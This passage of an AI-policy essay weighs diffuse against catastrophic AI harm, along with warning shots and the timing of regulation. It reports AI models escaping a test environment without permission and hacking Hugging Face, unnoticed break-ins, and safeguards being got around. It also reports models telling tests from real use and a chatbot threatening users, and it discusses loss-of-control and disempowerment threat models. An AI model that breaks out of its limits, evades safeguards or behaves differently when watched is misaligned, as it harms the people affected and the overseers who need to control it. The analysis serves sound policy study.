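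These calls may have helped bring the companies to the White House, but they had little visible effect on what the companies signed. The Accord does not slow anything down, and Basu summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The Accord does include a promise about models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents by then. The wording is fairly good evidence that the incidents influenced the Accord's content, but not that they were the reason for the Accord itself.

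The timing of the AI Kill Switch Act is stronger evidence. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, so the breach very probably determined when it appeared. But much of the work was probably already done, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, because few people could write a detailed bill and find a sponsor from the other party in two days.

### Whether near misses count

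Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people who expect a shock to change AI policy rely on it too much, partly because near misses have very little political weight. For example, an AI agent might order a dangerous pathogen, and the seller might become suspicious at the last moment. Leicht thinks such cases make good presentation slides but rarely make national headlines. If AI disasters gradually become more likely rather than larger, there may be no moderate disaster to serve as a warning before a very large one.

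Events since June 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim. The clearest counterexample came before the breach. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Commerce Department responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, although nobody had reported any harm. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to two leading models. The effect was brief because the department lifted the controls later in June.

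| Failure | Harm | Who responded | Existing power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | One death | Arizona's governor | Yes | Tests suspended in 8 days |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | California DMV | Yes | Permits suspended in 22 days |
| Fable 5 safeguards, 2026 | None reported | Commerce Department | Yes | Temporary export controls |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Some data and credentials exposed | Congress | Needed a new law | Bill in 7 days, no law by early December |
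| Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, 2026 | Limited | White House | Relied on consent | Voluntary accord in 75 days |
| Waymo, 2026 | None reported | California DMV | Yes | Freeway ban in 6 days |

Agencies that already have suitable powers have acted on single events with one victim or none, so the assumption that disasters are what usually moves regulators is too strong for them. It fits Congress better. The cause of the breach was clear and members had remedies ready, but senators could not agree on how much to require or whether to override state laws. The table can't show how often agencies act, because it leaves out failures that drew no response.

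Leicht's claim covers only decisive changes in AI policy, and voluntary audits may not qualify. The Hugging Face breach had a named victim and did some damage, so it was not a pure near miss. The Claude break-ins of April are a better example of what he means. They had no political effect for three months because not even Anthropic had noticed them.

Leicht also worries that people will discover AI's role in a cyberattack too late for it to matter. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent almost at once but could not tell whose it was. The public found out within a week only because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal group using a stolen model would have had no reason to do.

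His most relevant warning may be that the first shock has the largest effect, because people then take positions that later shocks do not easily change. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. If another model escapes in 2027, opponents of a law can point to the auditors the companies have already hired.

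## Which pattern AI harms are likely to follow

The argument for not waiting relies on the forecast that most AI harm will be diffuse. Some researchers agree, some expect a few disasters to cause most of the damage, and others expect small harms to weaken institutions until a disaster causes them to collapse. Small, scattered harms will probably make up most cases but may not cause most deaths, because even a small yearly chance of a very large disaster could add more expected deaths than all of them combined. The record so far is too short to show how large that chance is.

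### Small effects on a great many people

The simplest reason to expect diffuse harm is that so many people use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. If 700 million people each had one conversation a week, and one in two thousand of those conversations carried such a risk, there would be 350,000 of them every week.

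A risky conversation may do no harm, though, and AI also helps people. A chatbot that made 2 million people lonelier and 3 million less lonely would reduce loneliness overall. These are good reasons to doubt that the net harm is large, but they don't change the pattern, because the 2 million lonelier people would still be scattered and hard to find.

AI will also often be only one of several causes of a harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, which on its own would suggest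 a mixture of patterns.

Incentives may shift that mixture towards diffuse harm. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies have little reason to prevent diffuse harms because other people suffer them. Companies have more reason to fear lawsuits over a disaster, and Leicht expects that fear to make them concentrate on the largest dangers. If both are right, companies will reduce traceable harms faster than untraceable ones, and diffuse harms will make up a growing share of what is left. But this assumes companies know how to prevent the disasters they fear.

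### Whether safeguards remove the middle

Leicht also thinks safeguards could make modest disasters rare. A model that refuses dangerous requests will stop most casual troublemakers. The people who get past it will tend to be determined and well funded, and they may do harm in proportion to the effort they put in.

Suppose 1,000 amateurs a year would each use AI to harm ten people, and one organised group would harm 5,000. The group would account for a third of the 15,000 victims. Now suppose safeguards stop 99 percent of the amateurs but have only a 50 percent chance of stopping the group. The expected number of victims falls to 2,600, and the group accounts for 2,500 of them, or 96 percent. The safeguards would prevent more than 80 percent of the expected harm, but most of the remaining harm would be acute.

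Leicht's argument predicts many slight harms that no safeguard catches, a few very large ones, and little in between to serve as a warning. People sometimes use it instead to support the view that AI harm will be mostly diffuse.

The gap may not last. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall such models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Leicht accepts that the pattern could change if open-weight models catch up with the leading ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are only months behind. If so, amateurs may soon have capable models without effective safeguards, and mid-sized harms could become common.

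### Whether slow adoption gives people time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. When hospitals tried a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases.

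On this view, errors mostly show up while few people depend on the system, so disasters are unlikely and the main harms are gradual ones such as inequality, job losses and the decline of the free press. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that adoption has been as fast as it looks. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Both use and the systems' abilities have grown a great deal in the more than two years since.

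A more serious problem is that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a factory to use AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their case against expecting disasters from misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how much governments invest in defence.

Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, further claims that AI does harm when people deploy it, not while companies develop it. The Hugging Face breach is a counterexample, since OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. The damage was small, and better isolation might have prevented it. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual changes in hospitals and offices, but it doesn't rule out disasters elsewhere, because a model can escape before anyone has adopted it.

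### Losing influence without a takeover

The largest diffuse harm that researchers have proposed might kill nobody for a long time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically.
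2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, as when a rich company uses its money to change the law.
6. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or affect important decisions.

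A government that needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has a reason to keep them fairly content, even if it rigs its elections. That reason would be much weaker if the government got its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated weapons.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has little precedent. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that competition discourages opposition, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies may fall behind its rivals. *Who's in Charge?* suggests an intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the AI subtly shifts what those teams value, human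 values could lose influence even while people keep their jobs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain that influence. A city council that hands its budget to an AI system can take back control while it still has staff who understand budgets, but it might not be able to ten years after the last of them retires.

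These arguments are plausible but mostly theoretical. Measured job losses are still small, and nobody has shown that AI has made governments less responsive. The scenario is also hard to compare with a disaster, because people could be numerous and rich in a world they no longer controlled, and a count of deaths would not measure that harm.

### One fault in many places

One reason to expect acute disasters is that many services depend on a few AI models. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy.

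Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the systems are independent, about one hospital has a failure on an average day, and more than ten would fail on the same day only about once in 270,000 years. If all the hospitals share one system, they all fail on the same day, about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same, but hospitals can't send their patients elsewhere when all of them fail at once, so more people would probably die with the shared system. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could make fewer mistakes than people do and still cause more harm, if its rare failures bring down whole systems.

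A single fault in ordinary software has already caused sudden, widespread disruption. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to a program that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Even so, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and researchers found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

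The outage also shows what can limit such a disaster. Most computers did not run CrowdStrike's software, and the company has since released its updates in stages, so a fault should affect only a few machines at first. AI companies could also release updates in stages, and a hospital could keep a second model from a different supplier. The second model would help less if both suppliers had trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that systems sharing components or training data tend to reject the same individuals.

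A shared model can cause diffuse harm as well as acute harm. A fault that stops a service is obvious within minutes. But if a shared model missed 2 percent more tumours in every hospital, the deaths would be as diffuse as those from air pollution, and nobody could find the fault by comparing hospitals.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people worry too much about monoculture. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that formalized the concern mathematically. They conclude that some common objections to using a single algorithm fail and that none is decisive against monoculture in general. For instance, they doubt that it makes any one person more likely to be rejected everywhere. But an unfair pattern of rejections is a different problem from a simultaneous breakdown, so their argument does little to reassure a hospital about the risk of such a breakdown.

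Speed makes a breakdown harder to stop. *Financial Black Swans Driven by Ultrafast Machine Ecology* describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when people and trading programs produced a market crash in five minutes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to explain how this can happen. In a complex system whose parts react to each other quickly, small failures can combine into a catastrophe even if every part seems to work as designed. After the crash, regulators introduced rules that pause trading when prices move too fast. Markets, unlike power grids, can close for a few minutes without much harm.

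### Attacks and loss of control

People can also use AI to cause an acute disaster deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and says that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in attacks. It does not predict whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic because companies can use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals find them. They admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences and will be at real risk. A successful attack on one of these could do much more harm than an attack on a software company.

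The evidence on biological weapons comes largely from AI companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of these weapons.

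Reaching a threshold doesn't establish how likely an attack is, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it hard to say how much these barriers still matter. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the barriers, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA, than restrict the models. Better checks would reduce the chance of an engineered epidemic, but one that happened anyway would be just as acute.

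The disaster that has received the most attention is a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded, using evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet do this but were improving in relevant abilities. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's models left a test environment without permission, but this was not a loss of control in this sense because OpenAI could still shut them down.

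Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of the major risks. They argue that an AI system that misread its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would first fail at simpler tasks, so its owner would never give it important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly, its owner would stop using it. This argument applies to incompetent systems, but a capable one might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it too.

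They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk of a catastrophe may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, before better measurements ruled out a collision. But we have to act on what we know now. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, our best estimate is 1 percent, which is far too high to ignore when the harm would be so large.

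### Diffuse harm first, then a disaster

Kasirzadeh questions whether AI harms must follow only one of these patterns. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many less powerful AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a trigger, possibly a fairly modest one, causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

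Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made it difficult to know what to believe, and constant surveillance discourages dissent. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot coordinate a response because hardly anyone trusts them. In a healthier society, the same attacks might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

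Diffuse harm can turn a shock into a disaster. Suppose a power grid can cope with losing up to 20 percent of its supply at once. A larger loss happens about once a century, and a loss of more than 10 percent happens about once in 20 years. If the operator relies on AI to run the grid more cheaply and gradually lets the reserve fall by half, the chance of a collapse rises from 1 to 5 percent a year, although the shocks haven't changed. By the same formula that gave Vioxx's share of heart attacks, the missing reserve would be responsible for 80 percent of collapses, but reporters would mostly blame the storm or the hacker.

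Bales defends a similar view, which he calls a polycrisis, and divides it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make each other worse, and together they will be bad enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe. Good evidence already supports the first claim. The other two are much less certain, and Bales argues only that they are plausible enough to investigate.

Harms can make each other worse. For example, people who have often seen fake videos of politicians may ignore a real warning during a blackout. But Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that increases the danger. Societies also push back, as American states did when they passed laws on chatbots. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries, and resistance doesn't guarantee safety. Jedlička expects that the approach of very powerful AI could provoke conflict,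 with sudden breaks and reversals, before any such system exists. His criticism is therefore a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not a reason to think an acute disaster is less likely.

It is harder to show that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure can spread everywhere. She gives Covid-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern about accumulating harms but think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

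Even a temporary collapse can matter here. If diffuse harms make ordinary disasters more likely or more deadly, a count that attributes each death to either diffuse harms or a disaster will underestimate the diffuse harms.

### Why counting incidents cannot settle it

Almost all the AI incidents on record are small, so it is tempting to conclude that AI harm is mostly small too. This doesn't follow if the harms are heavy-tailed. The standard example is a Pareto distribution, in which the share of events larger than some size *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. Here *m* is the smallest size, and the tail index *a* determines how quickly large events become rare. When *a* is above 1, the worst fraction *p* of events causes this share of all the harm:

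share of harm = *p*^(1 − 1/*a*)

Suppose the smallest event harms one person.

| Tail index *a* | Victims of the median event | Average victims | Share of harm from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |

The typical event hardly changes as we go down the table, but the average rises about sevenfold, and the share of harm caused by the worst 1 percent of events rises from a twentieth to two thirds. Someone who read only a few ordinary incident reports could not tell which row of the table applied.

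There is no reason to expect every AI harm to follow one exact Pareto distribution. If they did, a few dozen incidents would be enough to distinguish an index of 3 from one of 1.1. But a chatbot that gives a child bad advice has very little in common with a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, so we can learn almost nothing about the second from thousands of records of the first. We can learn how large events behave only from other large events, and there have been very few. With five of them and an estimated index of 1.7, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 3.5, which includes every row of the table.

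The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence. ChatGPT came out about four years ago, and no AI disaster has killed a thousand people since. If such disasters happened at a steady rate of one every 16 months, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in four years. If the chance of one were 5 percent a year, there would be about an 81 percent chance of seeing none. The true rate is unlikely to be steady, because the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

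Kolt, like Lipsitch and colleagues, thinks lawmakers tend to neglect rare, extreme events. An incident database could reinforce this habit, since it would give them precise numbers for the small harms and zeros for the large ones.

### What forecasters expect

Since the record can't provide a probability, some researchers have asked people to estimate one. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, discussed their estimates for months. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the views that specialists in biology and biosecurity gave the previous winter.

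| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100? | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% |
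| Biology specialists, 2024–25 | Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in a given year? | 0.3% |
| Biology specialists, 2024–25 | The same, if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% |

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2100. That is an expected 96 million deaths, or 1.2 million a year, about as many as die on the world's roads. The superforecasters' forecast works out to about 220,000 a year. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

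The survey of researchers shows how unstable such answers are. Some were asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or disempowerment, and others were asked only about cases caused by losing control of AI. The second group's median answer was twice as high, although the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Disempowerment could also happen gradually, so the survey does not support one pattern over the other.

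The biology forecast is more useful because it covers a specific kind of event in the near future. Most specialists thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. If the specialists were right about the risk, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. They also thought better safeguards and checks on DNA orders could bring the total back down to 0.4 percent.

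We can compare this with the hypothetical chatbot that raised one cause of death by 3 percent and killed 300 of its 100 million users a year. With a billion users, it would kill 3,000 a year. An extra 1.2 percent annual chance of an epidemic that killed exactly 100,000 people would add an expected 1,200 deaths a year. But some epidemics would be much larger. If their sizes followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 3, the expected toll would be about 1,800 a year, still less than the chatbot's 3,000. With an index of 1.1, it would be about 9,000, even with each epidemic's toll capped at the world's population.

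Nobody has measured either the chatbot's effect or the index for AI-assisted epidemics. Forecasters are also less likely to ask about the chatbot than about the epidemics. A good forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will eventually accept, and a question about a 3 percent rise in a common cause of death may never have one.

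## Whether safety policy should wait for a disaster

Nobody knows how much of AI's harm will be diffuse and how much will come from disasters, but governments have to decide when to make rules. If they act early, they know little about the harm and may restrict the wrong thing. If they wait, so many people and companies may depend on the technology that changing it becomes very expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980.

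Collingridge thought there were ways to deal with the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite it without engaging much with his answers. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate mistakes, and choosing many small units over a few very large ones. These choices make a bad decision easier to reverse. A hospital that can switch between AI suppliers, for example, is harmed less if it chooses the wrong one.

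History also gives some reason for optimism. Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that rich countries let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up. Rules lagged behind the technology but mostly caught up, at least where the mechanism of harm was familiar and the damage was neither sudden nor irreversible. Parson thinks risks are harder to manage when the mechanism is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear boundaries. All three are often true of AI.

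A late rule may also face much stronger opponents. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between officials, who are still learning what to regulate, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. Waiting could also eliminate some options. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, and that governments might pass a point of no return without noticing. His test is whether governments could still enforce an international limit on training, which is a demanding standard. Weaker policies, such as making companies pay for the damage they cause, would remain possible for longer.

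### What happens during a 15-year delay

American rules on opioid prescribing came 10 to 15 years after good evidence of the harm. The effect of such a delay depends partly on how fast the technology changes. In the 1920s, the number of cars registered in the United States doubled about every six years. At that pace, the number would double two and a half times in 15 years.

AI changes much faster than cars did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how difficult a software task each model can do. If a model has a "time horizon" of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR now estimates that this horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, AI would by this measure change as much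 in about 11 months, or two and a half doublings, as cars did in 15 years. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, at which the same change would take about a year and a half.

The comparison is rough because a count of cars measures use, while a time horizon measures ability, mostly on tidy, self-contained software tasks. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The trend can't continue for 15 years, because 42 more doublings would produce a model that could do tasks that would take an expert billions of years.

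Delay also has different consequences for each kind of harm. At least 700 million people already use the leading AI systems every week, so that number can double only three or four more times before it includes everyone alive. Delaying action on a diffuse harm mainly allows victims to accumulate. The hypothetical chatbot that killed 3,000 of its billion users a year would kill 45,000 people in 15 years.

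The most important question about an acute disaster is whether a model becomes able to cause one before rules are in place. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If governments started only after extremely advanced AI had appeared, the safeguards would come too late.

### Waiting for evidence

One good reason to wait is that rules based on guesses can quickly go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

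China's own early rules had a similar problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*, the spread of generative AI made even their terminology obsolete, and the government had to respond again less than a year later. But a flawed rule does fairly little damage if the government can replace it within a year, whereas a ban on a useful kind of AI could do much more.

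Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a bar for evidence delays the rules that would produce it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since they can help produce the missing evidence.

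Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, such as registering the most advanced models, commissioning independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one. California and New York have since passed laws that make the leading AI companies publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

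Without such rules, officials see a biased selection of the evidence because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The evidence also can't include disasters that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Industries have also demanded proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". But people with nothing to gain from delay ask for evidence too, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who does so as one group.

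They are too quick, though, to dismiss the burden of paperwork. A report is useful only if a regulator has staff who can understand it and the authority to act on it. The EPA could limit fine particles within four years of the Six Cities study partly because it had both.

### Preparing for a policy window

Winter and Bullock want governments to build this capacity now and avoid heavy restrictions until they clearly need them. Companies would report on their most advanced models to a government office. The government would hire more AI specialists than it currently needs and could set up a reserve corps of outside experts to advise it in an emergency. Legislators could also pass if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

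The strategy fits Kingdon's finding that advocates need a solution ready before the problem gets attention. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that starts after a disaster will probably be ready only after attention has faded. The burden on companies can be small. Winter and Bullock describe a proposed federal reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, although someone would also have had to compile the test results. The rule was abandoned after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

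If-then rules need conditions that officials can check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that governments revise their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. METR's current tests couldn't show when AI had reached that point, because they become unreliable at task lengths of 16 hours.

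Governments could also abuse the powers they hold in reserve. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock don't recommend wider emergency powers. They describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

But without the power to act, even a well-informed government might have to wait for Congress in a crisis. California's Department of Motor Vehicles already controlled driverless car permits, so it could suspend Cruise's within weeks of the 2023 collision. In a separate case in 2026, it could bar Waymo from freeways within days. Using a similarly narrow power to suspend a dangerous model, with a time limit and a right of appeal, would be much faster than passing a new law, and the power would be harder to abuse than a general one over AI companies.

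Callander wants legislatures to give an agency clear authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to shop around for a friendlier regulator. The industry might still capture the agency, so the agency's staffing and powers matter. The opportunity to legislate may come without a disaster. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht predicts that Congress will feel it has to act in 2027, because neither party will want to face another election having done nothing about AI.

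### Persuading people without a disaster

Some people who worry about AI hope that a moderate disaster will persuade everyone else. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls this hope callous and mistaken. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it decides that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

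Elmore concludes that a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. The Soviet satellite Sputnik fits this account well. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* notes that Congress passed a large education law less than a year after the launch, and argues that such events show people why facts they already know matter. Americans in 1957 already feared Soviet missiles, so they didn't need anyone to explain why a Soviet rocket was important.

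The breach at Hugging Face fits it too. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about the incident was new and asks why it had such an effect. One answer is that people were expecting something like it. Hugging Face's first announcement compared the intrusion to a scenario "the industry has been forecasting" (quoted in Hendrix, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, 2026). Fortune published *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility. But people agreed much less about what to do next, and Congress passed no law.

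It is hard to persuade people with a warning shot because nothing terrible has happened yet, so they can see it as either a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. The writer Gwern makes this point in a comment quoted by one of Elmore's readers, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Elmore's account is also hard to test, because she can explain any warning that fails by saying that the public wasn't ready for it.

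Politicians might be easier to persuade if they thought they were in danger themselves. Most of the disasters that changed the law killed other people, so politicians could delay without risking their own lives. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including politicians, so they might take it as seriously as a possible war.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, since governments understood how destructive they would be before anyone had tested one. But the American and British governments responded by hurrying to build them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but never agreed on the terms. Fear for their own safety could likewise lead governments to race for the most powerful AI. That fear would also do little about diffuse harms, such as a slight rise in loneliness, because ministers don't expect to die from them.

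### Adapting to harms as they come

Bernardi and colleagues assume that some dangerous AI abilities will spread, and ask how society can reduce the damage. It can make a harmful use more difficult (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence) or limit the consequences (remedy). Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff and steal its designs. The company could keep staff contact details private, train staff to recognise the emails, and leave false documents on its servers to mislead anyone who buys the stolen files.

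Adaptation does not require a government to control every developer, and such control will become harder as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Adaptation can also preserve more of AI's benefits. Blocking a model from discussing viruses may frustrate students and medical researchers as well as terrorists, but checks on orders for synthetic DNA mostly affect people who are trying to buy something dangerous.

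Adaptation can be very slow, however. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that it took decades to reduce smoking after people understood the danger, and that the effects of AI are often harder to trace. Remedies also do little for some harms. A country can rerun a manipulated election, but compensation cannot bring back people who died in an epidemic. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation alongside rules for developers, and want companies to release powerful models in stages so that society has more time to adjust.

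### When the first shock misleads people

Even a well-prepared government can respond badly if it doesn't know that AI was involved in a disaster. Leicht warns that public attention peaks when the harm occurs, while investigators may identify AI's role much later. Establishing the origin of an epidemic, for example, could take years. If AI had helped someone design the virus, governments might invest in vaccines and never deal with the model, which could then help someone attack a power grid. Leicht recommends investing in ways to identify AI's role in crimes and disasters quickly, while people are still paying attention.

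The first shock may also come from a fairly minor problem. If AI companies concentrate on preventing the largest harms, one they gave less attention may get through, such as a fake video that causes a stock-market panic. Politicians might then pass a law on fake videos and feel they had dealt with AI. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built to stop an attack like those of the First World War, which German forces went around in 1940. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* raises a similar concern about chatbot laws, which could let Congress claim to have acted while party disputes still blocked action on cybersecurity and job losses.

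A law prompted by the wrong shock can still be useful if it is broad enough, as the American drug law of 1938 was. After a panic over a fake video, a law that let an agency investigate any serious AI failure would be much more useful than one that only required labels on videos. Someone would have to draft the broader version beforehand, because legislators in a hurry will probably address only what they have just seen.

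### Measures that suit both patterns

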